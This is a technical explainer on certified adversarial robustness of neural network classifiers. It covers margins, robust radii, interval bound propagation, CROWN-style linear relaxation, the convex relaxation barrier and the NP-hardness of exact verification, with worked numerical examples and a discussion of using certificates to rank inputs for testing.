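# Certified robustness of neural networks, and whether certificates can guide test selection

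## What a robustness certificate says, and what test selection is for

In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit will alter a neural network's prediction. The networks are mostly classifiers, which take an input such as an image, score each class in a fixed list, and predict the class with the highest score. Test selection, a practice from software testing, means choosing which inputs to check first when there is too little time or money to check them all. Methods for computing certificates also produce a number for each input that roughly measures how far the prediction is from changing. Whether testers can use that number to find a network's weak spots is an open question.

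### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network changes its prediction. The alteration can be too small to see or hear. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to work by Battista Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and, independently, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues soon after. Researchers call a program that searches for adversarial examples an attack, even if nobody means harm. Most attacks use the gradient to compute which small change to the input would most reduce the network's confidence in its current prediction, then make that change and repeat.

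When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the allowed limit, or one exists and the search missed it. Searches have often missed them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on an effect that deprives attacks of useful gradients. Attacks designed around this effect could still find adversarial examples.

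Attacks can also miss the closest adversarial example on networks that don't hide their gradients. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough to analyse exactly, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In many instances, the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer to the original image than the best one a strong attack had found. A gradient search stops when no small step improves the result, even though a better solution may exist elsewhere. Starting the search from random nearby points did not help much.

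### The certificate as a minimum

A proof has to cover every allowed change to an input, so the allowed changes must be defined first. The perturbation set of an input x is usually the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in some norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change to an image is the largest change to any single colour value of any pixel. A common limit is ε = 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

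Next comes the margin. Let y be the class that the network predicts for the original input x, and let F_j be the score of class j. The margin at any input x′ is

m(x′) = F_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x′),

the score of y minus the score of its strongest rival. While the margin is positive, the prediction is still y. A certificate at ε is therefore a proof that

the minimum of m(x′), over all x′ in the perturbation set, is greater than zero.

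*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, states the problem in this form but defines y as the true class. Researchers can do that because their benchmark images come with labels. A tester with unlabelled inputs can only use the predicted class.

A large margin at x does not guarantee a large minimum margin around x. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A second network, built to limit how fast its scores can change, has a certificate for the same image out to about 0.24.

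Suppose an input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and the margin is 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.8. At the input (0.5, 0.3) the margin is 0.4. If each value may move by up to ε, the worst move lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the margin by 4ε. At ε = 0.05 the minimum margin is 0.2, which is a certificate because it is positive. At ε = 0.15 the minimum is −0.2, and the input (0.35, 0.45) is a counterexample. The minimum is easy to compute exactly here because the margin is a linear function of the input. A real network's margin bends in thousands of places, and most of the work in certification goes into bounding the minimum without checking every linear piece.

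### Bracketing the robust radius

The robust radius is the largest distance within which the prediction does not change. In the toy case, it is 0.1. For a real network, it is usually unknown, but there are two ways to approach it.

The certified radius, the largest ε that a given method can prove, is a lower bound on the robust radius. Suppose a cruder method shows only that the margin cannot drop by more than 5ε. It certifies the toy input out to 0.08. An attack can give an upper bound. If it finds the input (0.38, 0.42), where the margin is −0.08, then the prediction changes within a distance of 0.12. The robust radius therefore lies between 0.08 and 0.12, and a better proof or a better attack narrows that range.

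To narrow such brackets, Carlini and colleagues started with zero as the lower end and the distance of an adversarial example from a known attack as the upper end. They then ran an exact verifier, Reluplex, at a distance in between. If Reluplex proved that no adversarial example existed within that distance, they raised the lower end. If it found one, they lowered the upper end. They repeated this until the gap was below 0.001. In the 38 of 90 ℓ∞ searches that finished on their ordinary network, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, so the attack did well on average. But when it overshot the minimum for one target class, it often overshot for many others on the same image. For one digit, in a network trained to resist attacks, the true minimum was 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's distance.

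The upper end is valid only if the altered input lies inside the perturbation set. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined a published attack that had apparently reduced a defence's robustness to almost zero, and found that some of the attack's changes exceeded the 8/255 limit by a factor of up to 20. When the limit was enforced, the defence kept a good part of its robustness.

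### Sound, complete, and certified accuracy

A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an allowed change to the input can alter. Soundness keeps the certified radius at or below the robust radius. Some methods are sound only with a stated probability. The best known is randomised smoothing, in which the network classifies many noisy copies of an input and the method takes the most common answer. Li and colleagues define the probabilistic version of soundness using a small number α. If an input is not robust, the method must withhold the certificate with probability at least 1 − α, for instance 99.9%.

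The proof of soundness applies to the method on paper, so the code a tester runs can still be unsound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that existing certifier programs had flaws an attacker could exploit. Brau and colleagues recount one demonstration in which a program certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. This was partly due to a numerical shortcut that can underestimate how fast the scores change, which inflates the radius.

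A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. For networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. An incomplete method computes only a lower bound on the minimum margin. If the bound is above zero, the certificate is as valid as one from a complete method. If it is not, an allowed change may alter the prediction, or the bound may be too loose. The output doesn't distinguish between these cases, so, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out, it doesn't show which robust inputs the verifier missed.

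Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method certifies at a stated ε. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. If an attack changes the prediction on 250 of those 900 and a verifier certifies 500 of the others, certified accuracy is 50% and true robust accuracy is at most 65%. The remaining 150 correctly classified images are undecided, because the attack failed on them and the verifier could not certify them.

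Because of those undecided images, a low certified accuracy may be due to the method as much as to the network. *Certified error rates for neural networks* (de Benito Delgado, 2022) describes an early method that certified fewer than 10% of inputs, even at a very small ε, on networks trained to withstand attacks. It also notes that the inputs a tighter method left undecided had small margins under attack, meaning the attacks had almost succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that incomplete methods mostly fail to certify high robustness for networks trained against attacks, even where complete methods can do so on small ones.

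### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. If the network is wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the perturbation set. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require the true answer to be available when the network runs, and no current approach comes close to that.

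Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with a probability of 0.75. Changing the input never changes the prediction, so every input gets a certificate, yet the classifier is wrong nine times out of ten on a test set with ten equally common classes. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe the certified radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, rather than to the nearest mistake. If the original prediction is wrong, the nearest input with a different prediction might be classified correctly.

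The same thing happens in realistic networks. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The change looks natural to people but is large when measured by a norm. A classifier protected by randomised smoothing mislabelled the altered image and certified it with a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificate is correct, since every image within 0.24 of the altered one does get the same label, but that label is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones at all four noise levels tested, while on ImageNet they had clearly smaller radii at two of the three. Because the researchers built these images to have large certified radii, the result shows that wrongly labelled images can have large radii, but not how often this happens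 among ordinary errors.

The perturbation set itself can also be wrong, for example by being so wide that it contains inputs whose true class has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 under the ℓ∞ norm, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit to make people read them as different digits. On the examples they made by hand, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept its original prediction, as certified, after the digit had changed. Handmade changes altered people's reading in 88% of cases at ε = 0.4 and in 26% at ε = 0.3. The problem has no easy fix, because Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgement of class is as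 hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

The perturbation set may instead be too narrow, and a certificate doesn't cover inputs outside it. A small ℓ∞ limit excludes a slight rotation of the image, which moves almost every pixel, and a conspicuous sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. De Benito Delgado adds that the set also omits new photographs from the same source as the training data, on which networks often fail because they have learned the quirks of their training images.

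### The tester's problem

For most neural network tasks, inputs are plentiful but correct answers are expensive to obtain. People have to label the test inputs because, as Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, nobody would need the network if a program could supply the right answers. Often several annotators check one another's labels, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that fields such as medical diagnosis require annotators with expert knowledge.

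The purpose of test selection is to uncover as many problems as possible within the labelling budget. Strictly, selection means picking a subset and discarding the rest, while prioritisation means ranking the whole pool so that a tester can start at the top and stop when the money runs out. A ranking yields a selection of any size, because the tester can take that many items from the top.

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers stop labelling once the estimated share of new labels that reveal a fault falls below c/v, where c is the cost of a label and v is the value of finding a fault. If a label costs 2 dollars and a fault is worth 40, labelling is worthwhile as long as at least one new label in twenty reveals a fault. In the paper's experiments, testers following such a rule would have found 65–84% of the faults with 9–31% of the labelling budget. Savings of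 that size depend on ranking the inputs so that errors are near the top.

Finding errors is different from estimating how common they are. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, treats ranking inputs by likely error, choosing a sample to estimate accuracy, and choosing data for retraining as distinct tasks. A sample for estimating accuracy should resemble the pool it is drawn from. A good ranking concentrates errors at the top, so a tester who used the error rate there as an estimate for the network would greatly overestimate how often the network is wrong.

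### Three aims for a ranking

"Finding problems" can mean several things, and the distinction between stability and correctness separates them.

| | No allowed change alters the prediction | Some allowed change alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction correct** | Robust and correct | Fragile input |
| **Prediction wrong** | Misclassified, and stable in its error | Misclassified, and unstable |

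Test selection usually aims to find misclassified inputs, which fill both cells of the table's bottom row. Confirming that an input is misclassified requires a label. A certificate distinguishes the table's columns, so it can help find misclassified inputs only to the extent that they are concentrated in the right-hand column.

Another aim of test selection is to find fragile inputs, which the network classifies correctly but would assign to another class after some allowed change. A certificate bears directly on fragility. An attack can show without a label that a prediction changes, but a label is needed to tell whether the input was fragile or misclassified from the start.

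The last aim is to decide where to spend attack or verification time. The scarce resource is now computation. Exact verification solves a hard problem separately for each input, and most of the ℓ∞ searches ran out of time even on Carlini and colleagues' tiny network. Attacking an input that already has a certificate at the same ε wastes effort, as does trying to certify one that an attack has already broken. A tester therefore wants to know which of the undecided inputs will yield an answer soonest.

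All three aims use certificates to rank inputs, which requires the right order but not the guarantee that a proof needs. Suppose three inputs have robust radii of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. One method certifies them at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and another at 0.09, 0.08 and 0.25. At ε = 0.05, the first method proves none of the inputs robust and the second proves all three. But the first ranks them correctly by fragility, while the second reverses the first two. Loose certificates still rank inputs correctly if they are equally loose for every input, and an unsound estimate could also do so. For finding misclassified inputs, even exact robust radii would help only if wrong predictions tend to change more easily than right ones, which Cullen and colleagues regard as a heuristic without theoretical backing.

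## Computing output bounds layer by layer

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds constants. It then usually applies an activation function to each result, most often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. Many incomplete verifiers work through the same layers with the whole perturbation set instead of a single input. At each layer they compute limits on the values the neurons can take, and they finish with a lower bound on the margin. The limits must include every value that can occur, or the method would be unsound, but they may also include values that never occur, which makes the bound loose.

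A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. The neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1.

At the input A = (1, 0.5), the margin is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. With ε = 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm, x₁ can range from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The true minimum is easy to find by hand. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, x₁ cancels out, and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If x₂ is larger, the second ReLU outputs zero, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is above 1.1. The minimum is therefore 0.1, and the prediction is robust. The same reasoning gives a robust radius of 0.45, at which x₂ can fall to 0.05 and the margin to zero.

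This took two cases because one neuron is unstable, meaning its input can be negative or positive. A network with n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so the methods in this section avoid splitting into cases and accept a looser bound.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation stores two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit on its value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the new midpoints and half-widths are

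μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Dropping the signs gives the worst case, in which every value moves in the direction that does the most damage. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns an interval from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0).

Around A, the inputs have midpoints 1 and 0.5 and half-widths of 0.4. The formula gives z₁ a midpoint of 1.5 and z₂ a midpoint of 0.5, both with a half-width of 0.8. So z₁ lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and z₂ between −0.3 and 1.3. The ReLUs leave the first interval unchanged and raise the lower end of the second to 0. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.7 − 1.3 − 0.1 = −0.7. This is negative, so the method gives no certificate, even though the prediction is robust.

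The bound is loose because it combines values that cannot occur together. The first neuron outputs 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.6, and the second outputs 1.3 only if x₁ is 1.4. Once each neuron has its own interval, the calculation treats the two intervals as independent, even though both neurons depend on the same x₁.

For this network, the interval bound is 0.9 − 4ε, whereas the true minimum is 0.9 − 2ε. The certified radius is therefore 0.225, half the robust radius. For perturbations up to this radius, z₂ cannot be negative, so the network is linear throughout the perturbation set. The bound is therefore loose only because it treats the neurons separately, not because of the bend in the ReLU.

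A verifier can avoid some of this loss in the last layer by subtracting the formulas for the class scores before bounding them. Suppose one class has the score h + 1 and its rival has the score h, where h is a hidden value between 0 and 1. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1 for the first and at most 1 for the second, which guarantees only that the margin is at least 0. Subtracting first gives a margin of exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the final linear layer with the margin calculation.

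Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds can loosen quickly with depth. If we stack several layers with the weights of the example's first layer, and make the constants large enough to keep every ReLU active, every two layers double the inputs. The true half-widths therefore double, while the interval half-widths quadruple. After ten layers, the intervals are 32 times too wide, even though no ReLU has changed its input. Training can avoid this by finding weights that suit interval bounds, which is why the method is useful in training.

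### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with linear functions instead of fixed numbers, so terms that come from a shared input can still cancel. Two closely related versions are CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018) and DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019).

The verifier first needs limits l and u on each neuron's input z. If l is at least zero, the ReLU outputs z. If u is at most zero, it outputs zero. Both cases are exact. For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive, and no single line matches the ReLU over the whole range. The verifier therefore encloses it between two lines. The upper one joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range:

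ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower one passes through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, z₁ is always positive, so its ReLU needs no relaxation. For z₂, with l = −0.3 and u = 1.3, the upper line is 0.8125(z₂ + 0.3).

The next step is backward substitution. Starting from the formula for the margin, the verifier replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive weight and the upper line where the weight is negative. It then writes each z in terms of the layer before and repeats the process until only the network's inputs remain. The example needs one round:

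m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.34375.

Both coefficients are positive, so the smallest value is at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where the bound is −0.05. This is still too low for a certificate, but it is much closer to 0.1 than the interval bound of −0.7. Most of the improvement comes from x₁, which now has a single coefficient of 1 − 0.8125 instead of lowering the bound twice.

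The minimum of the final linear function can be calculated directly. If the function's coefficients form the vector a and its value at the original input is v, the minimum under the ℓ∞ norm is v − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). Here v is 0.75, ε is 0.4 and the absolute coefficients add up to 2, so the minimum is 0.75 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.05. For the ℓ2 norm, the verifier replaces the sum with the Euclidean length of a, and for the ℓ1 norm, with the largest absolute coefficient.

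The lines depend on ε because a larger perturbation set gives wider limits l and u. Zhang and colleagues therefore find the certified radius by binary search, recomputing the lines for each ε they try. In the example, the algebra is short enough to do directly. Up to ε = 0.25, no neuron is unstable and the bound is exact. For larger ε, the bound is 1.15 − 3ε.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.4 | Radius |
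|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.9 − 4ε | −0.7 | 0.225 (certified) |
| Linear relaxation | 1.15 − 3ε, for ε above 0.25 | −0.05 | about 0.383 (certified) |
| True minimum | 0.9 − 2ε | 0.1 | 0.45 (robust) |

CROWN also covers activation functions that curve instead of bending at one point, such as the sigmoid and tanh. The verifier bounds such a function between l and u with a tangent or the line joining the endpoints, depending on how the function curves there.

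### Choosing the lower slope

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for an unstable ReLU, but some give tighter bounds than others. The slope played no part in the calculation above, because the unstable neuron has a negative weight and only its upper line was needed. It does matter for an upper bound on m, which a verifier would need if m were the input to a neuron in a deeper network. Putting αz₂ in place of the second ReLU gives

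m ≤ (1 − α)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂ − 0.1,

which is at most 2.2 − 0.5α on the perturbation set. With α = 0 the bound is 2.2, no better than intervals. With α = 1 it is 1.7, which is the true maximum.

CROWN minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU by setting α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This correctly gives α = 1 for z₂. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. In the example, that makes α = 0.8125 and the bound about 1.79. Verifiers based on zonotopes, the shapes these parallel lines produce, use the same relaxation. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's adaptive choice raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius over Fast-Lin's by 21% on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

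Minimising the area for each neuron doesn't always give the tightest bound on the network's output. Suppose we need a lower bound on ReLU(z) − z/2, where z lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of −0.5, while a slope of 0.5 cancels the second term and gives exactly 0. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with z, but CROWN's rule uses only l and u.

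*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as adjustable. Its method, now known as α-CROWN, computes the lower bound, then uses gradients to adjust the slopes and raise the bound. The bound is valid for whatever slopes the search has reached, so the search can stop at any time. The computation runs well on graphics processors.

The slower alternative is to solve a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The program can use both lower lines, z and 0, for each ReLU at once, but for the same limits l and u on the hidden neurons, it gives the same bound as the best possible slopes. Xu and colleagues can sometimes get a better bound because they also adjust the slopes used to compute those limits, whereas the linear program takes the limits as given. In the worked example, neither adjustment changes the bound of −0.05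 on the margin, because the limits on z₂ are already exact and the bound does not depend on the lower slope.

### Cost and depth

Linear relaxation takes more computation than intervals because it computes each hidden neuron's limits with a separate backward substitution through all the earlier layers. For L layers of n neurons, Li and colleagues give a time complexity on the order of L·n² for intervals, and Zhang and colleagues give L²·n³ for CROWN. The ratio is L·n, the total number of neurons. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CROWN took about 4 seconds per image on one processor core for the four-layer MNIST network and 17 seconds for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

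Linear relaxation also gets looser with depth, but for a different reason from intervals. It is exact on stable neurons, so it would lose no precision on the stack of active ReLUs described earlier. The error comes from unstable neurons. If a neuron's input ranges from −r to r, its upper line lies up to r/2 above the ReLU, so doubling the range doubles the possible error. Loose limits in one layer widen the limits in the next, which makes more neurons appear unstable and increases the error at each one.

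In Zhang and colleagues' results, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.026 for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.010 for one with four. This drop is consistent with bounds loosening as layers are added, but these are different trained networks, so some of it may reflect a smaller true robust radius in the four-layer network.

The looseness can also vary between inputs to the same network, which matters when ranking them. In the worked example, the input (2, 0.5) and A both have a robust radius of 0.45. Around (2, 0.5), the second neuron stays positive well beyond that distance, so linear relaxation certifies the full 0.45, compared with about 0.383 at A.

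Semidefinite relaxations keep information about pairs of neurons but require much more computation. As de Benito Delgado explains, a ReLU with input z and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or z. It involves products of variables, and the method gives each product its own entry in a matrix. For an actual input, every entry would be the product of two numbers from the same list, which greatly restricts the form of the matrix. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that makes the problem convex and therefore much easier to minimise.

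For random networks with d inputs and m hidden neurons, de Benito Delgado reports that the bounds on the worst-case margin grow like m·d for linear programs and like m√d + d√m for semidefinite ones. When d and m are both 10,000, the linear-program bound is 50 times larger, ignoring constant factors. But with standard solvers, the running time of the semidefinite method grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, which limits it to a few thousand neurons. A later version that avoids those solvers reached about 20,000.

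Li and colleagues order these methods from loosest to tightest as intervals, zonotopes, CROWN-type linear bounds, linear programs, semidefinite relaxations, and multi-neuron relaxations, which constrain several neurons jointly. In their survey, the first three scale to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the rest only to CIFAR-10. The order is a general guide with exceptions. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a linear program can be tighter than a semidefinite relaxation, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

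### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many variants of linear relaxation. Salman and colleagues showed that there is a limit to how close the bounds from such variants can get to the true minimum.

The limit comes from the shape that encloses each ReLU. The upper line and both lower lines, z and 0, form a triangle containing the allowed pairs of input and output. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of that neuron alone can be tighter. Getting the best bound for the whole network from these triangles takes a series of linear programs. The first ones compute the tightest l and u for every hidden neuron, and the last finds the lowest margin consistent with all the triangles.

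Salman and colleagues proved that no method in a large class can produce a tighter bound than this one. The class includes Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes, and methods that work on the dual problem, an alternative formulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. α-CROWN can approach this bound by adjusting its slopes but cannot produce a tighter one, because it still relaxes each neuron separately.

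The worked example is already at this limit. At x = (0.6, 0.1), the second neuron's input and true output are both 0.5. The triangle allows any output from 0.5 to 0.65, and the linear program's solution uses 0.65 because that lowers the margin most. The excess of 0.15 equals the gap between −0.05 and 0.1.

Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling for real networks to find out whether it matters in practice. They had to solve a linear program for each limit on each hidden neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with a fast greedy method from the same class, and also ran an exact verifier with a time limit of one hour per problem. The table below shows certified accuracies, converted from their error rates, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column is an upper limit on the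 true robust accuracy, based on the counterexamples the exact verifier found.

| Training and ε | Greedy method | Best single-neuron relaxation | Exact verifier | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Against attacks, 0.03 | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For easy certification, 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

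In the third row, the best possible relaxation certifies about 10 percentage points more images than the greedy method, but at least 27 points fewer than are actually robust. So even the best improvement to the greedy method within this class would leave most of the shortfall. In the last row, the barrier has little effect on a network trained to make its relaxation tight.

Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or against attacks, the distance at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. Unlike the comparison with the exact verifier, these ratios may overstate the looseness, because an attack can miss the closest adversarial example.

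### Constraints that pass the barrier

The proof applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately. In the worked example, one joint constraint on the two neurons is enough to pass the barrier. Throughout the perturbation set,

ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.8125z₂ + 0.1875z₁ − 0.0375.

The inequality holds at all four corners of the set, and because the ReLU is convex and the right-hand side is linear, it also holds everywhere in between. At x = (0.6, 0.1), where z₁ = 0.7 and z₂ = 0.5, it limits the second neuron's output to 0.5, which excludes the false value of 0.65. Substituting the inequality into the margin gives m ≥ 1.625x₂ − 0.0625. The smallest value of this bound is 0.1, which is the margin's true minimum.

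An inequality like this is called a cutting plane. It holds for every real input but excludes some of the impossible points that the relaxation allowed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which adds cutting planes to the optimised linear bounds of α-CROWN and also splits the problem into cases.

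The tightness of a multi-neuron bound depends on which neurons are constrained together. An early method, k-ReLU, jointly constrains groups of up to k unstable neurons. The worked example has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU would produce the same triangle as before and a bound of −0.05. The constraint that tightens this bound involves z₁, which is stable. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a network computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle and k-ReLU both give an upper bound of 1.5. Relating the one unstable ReLU to all the inputs of its layer gives the correct value of 1.

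A method can also pass the barrier while still relaxing one neuron's output at a time, if its constraints use more information about that neuron's inputs than their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses such constraints and reports that its fast algorithm beat the strongest method possible under the barrier.

Joint constraints take a lot of computation, and a network has a vast number of possible groups of neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons for joint constraints, and ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest.

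### Limits of every convex relaxation

Mao and colleagues proved that joint constraints cannot make a relaxation exact for every network, even with unlimited computation. On some networks, the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer can have an arbitrarily large error.

The simplest example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two ReLU outputs, u₁ and u₂. Either output can reach 2, but only while the other is zero. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1 for values the first layer can produce. But a convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the formula gives 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make this error arbitrarily large.

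Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the problem. If a method handles any fixed fraction of the layers at once, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can insert layers that pass values on unchanged to separate the two parts of the network that the method would need to consider together. They call this worst-case result a universal convex barrier. It concerns networks built to defeat a given relaxation, so it doesn't show how large the error is on trained networks.

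Joint constraints still have a theoretical advantage over single-neuron ones. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studied which functions can be represented by a network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. The triangle and DeepPoly relaxations allow this for convex piecewise linear functions of one input, and multi-neuron relaxations allow it for all piecewise linear functions of one input. Mao and colleagues recount that single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. The worked example has the same difficulty with a minimum instead of a maximum, because its margin around A equals x₂ + min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1.

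By contrast, Mao and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear function can be represented by some network for which a relaxation with joint constraints on each layer gives exact bounds. Their proof doesn't give a practical verifier, because building that network requires knowing the exact bounds in advance.

Splitting the perturbation set into smaller parts can also make the bounds exact. Mao and colleagues show that multi-neuron relaxations never need more parts than single-neuron ones in the worst case, and sometimes need exponentially fewer, although each part takes longer to bound. They conclude that a complete verifier cannot rely on convex relaxation alone and should split the problem into cases and use relaxation as a subroutine to bound each one.

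## Exact verification by splitting cases, and its errors

Each ReLU in a network is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the margin becomes a linear function of the input, and a linear program can find its lowest value among the inputs that produce those states. Checking every combination of states therefore gives an exact answer. Twenty unstable neurons can produce about a million combinations, so exact verifiers save work by ruling out many at once.

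### Why exact verification is NP-hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. No known algorithm does this quickly for every formula.

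A ReLU network can represent such a formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false only if x₁ and x₃ are 0 and x₂ is 1. The neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Inputs such as 0.5 are not truth values, so for each variable x the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

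Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. None of them can be negative, so the margin reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every value is 0.5. A certificate for that set would prove the formula unsatisfiable, and a counterexample would be a solution to it. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

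This result concerns the worst case, and many individual networks can be verified. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, using components inspired by those of Katz and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues report that four programs solved all 100.

### Describing a ReLU to a general solver

One way to verify a network exactly is to use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe a counterexample: the input lies in the perturbation set, every layer's equations hold, and the margin is at most zero. If no values satisfy all the conditions, the prediction is robust.

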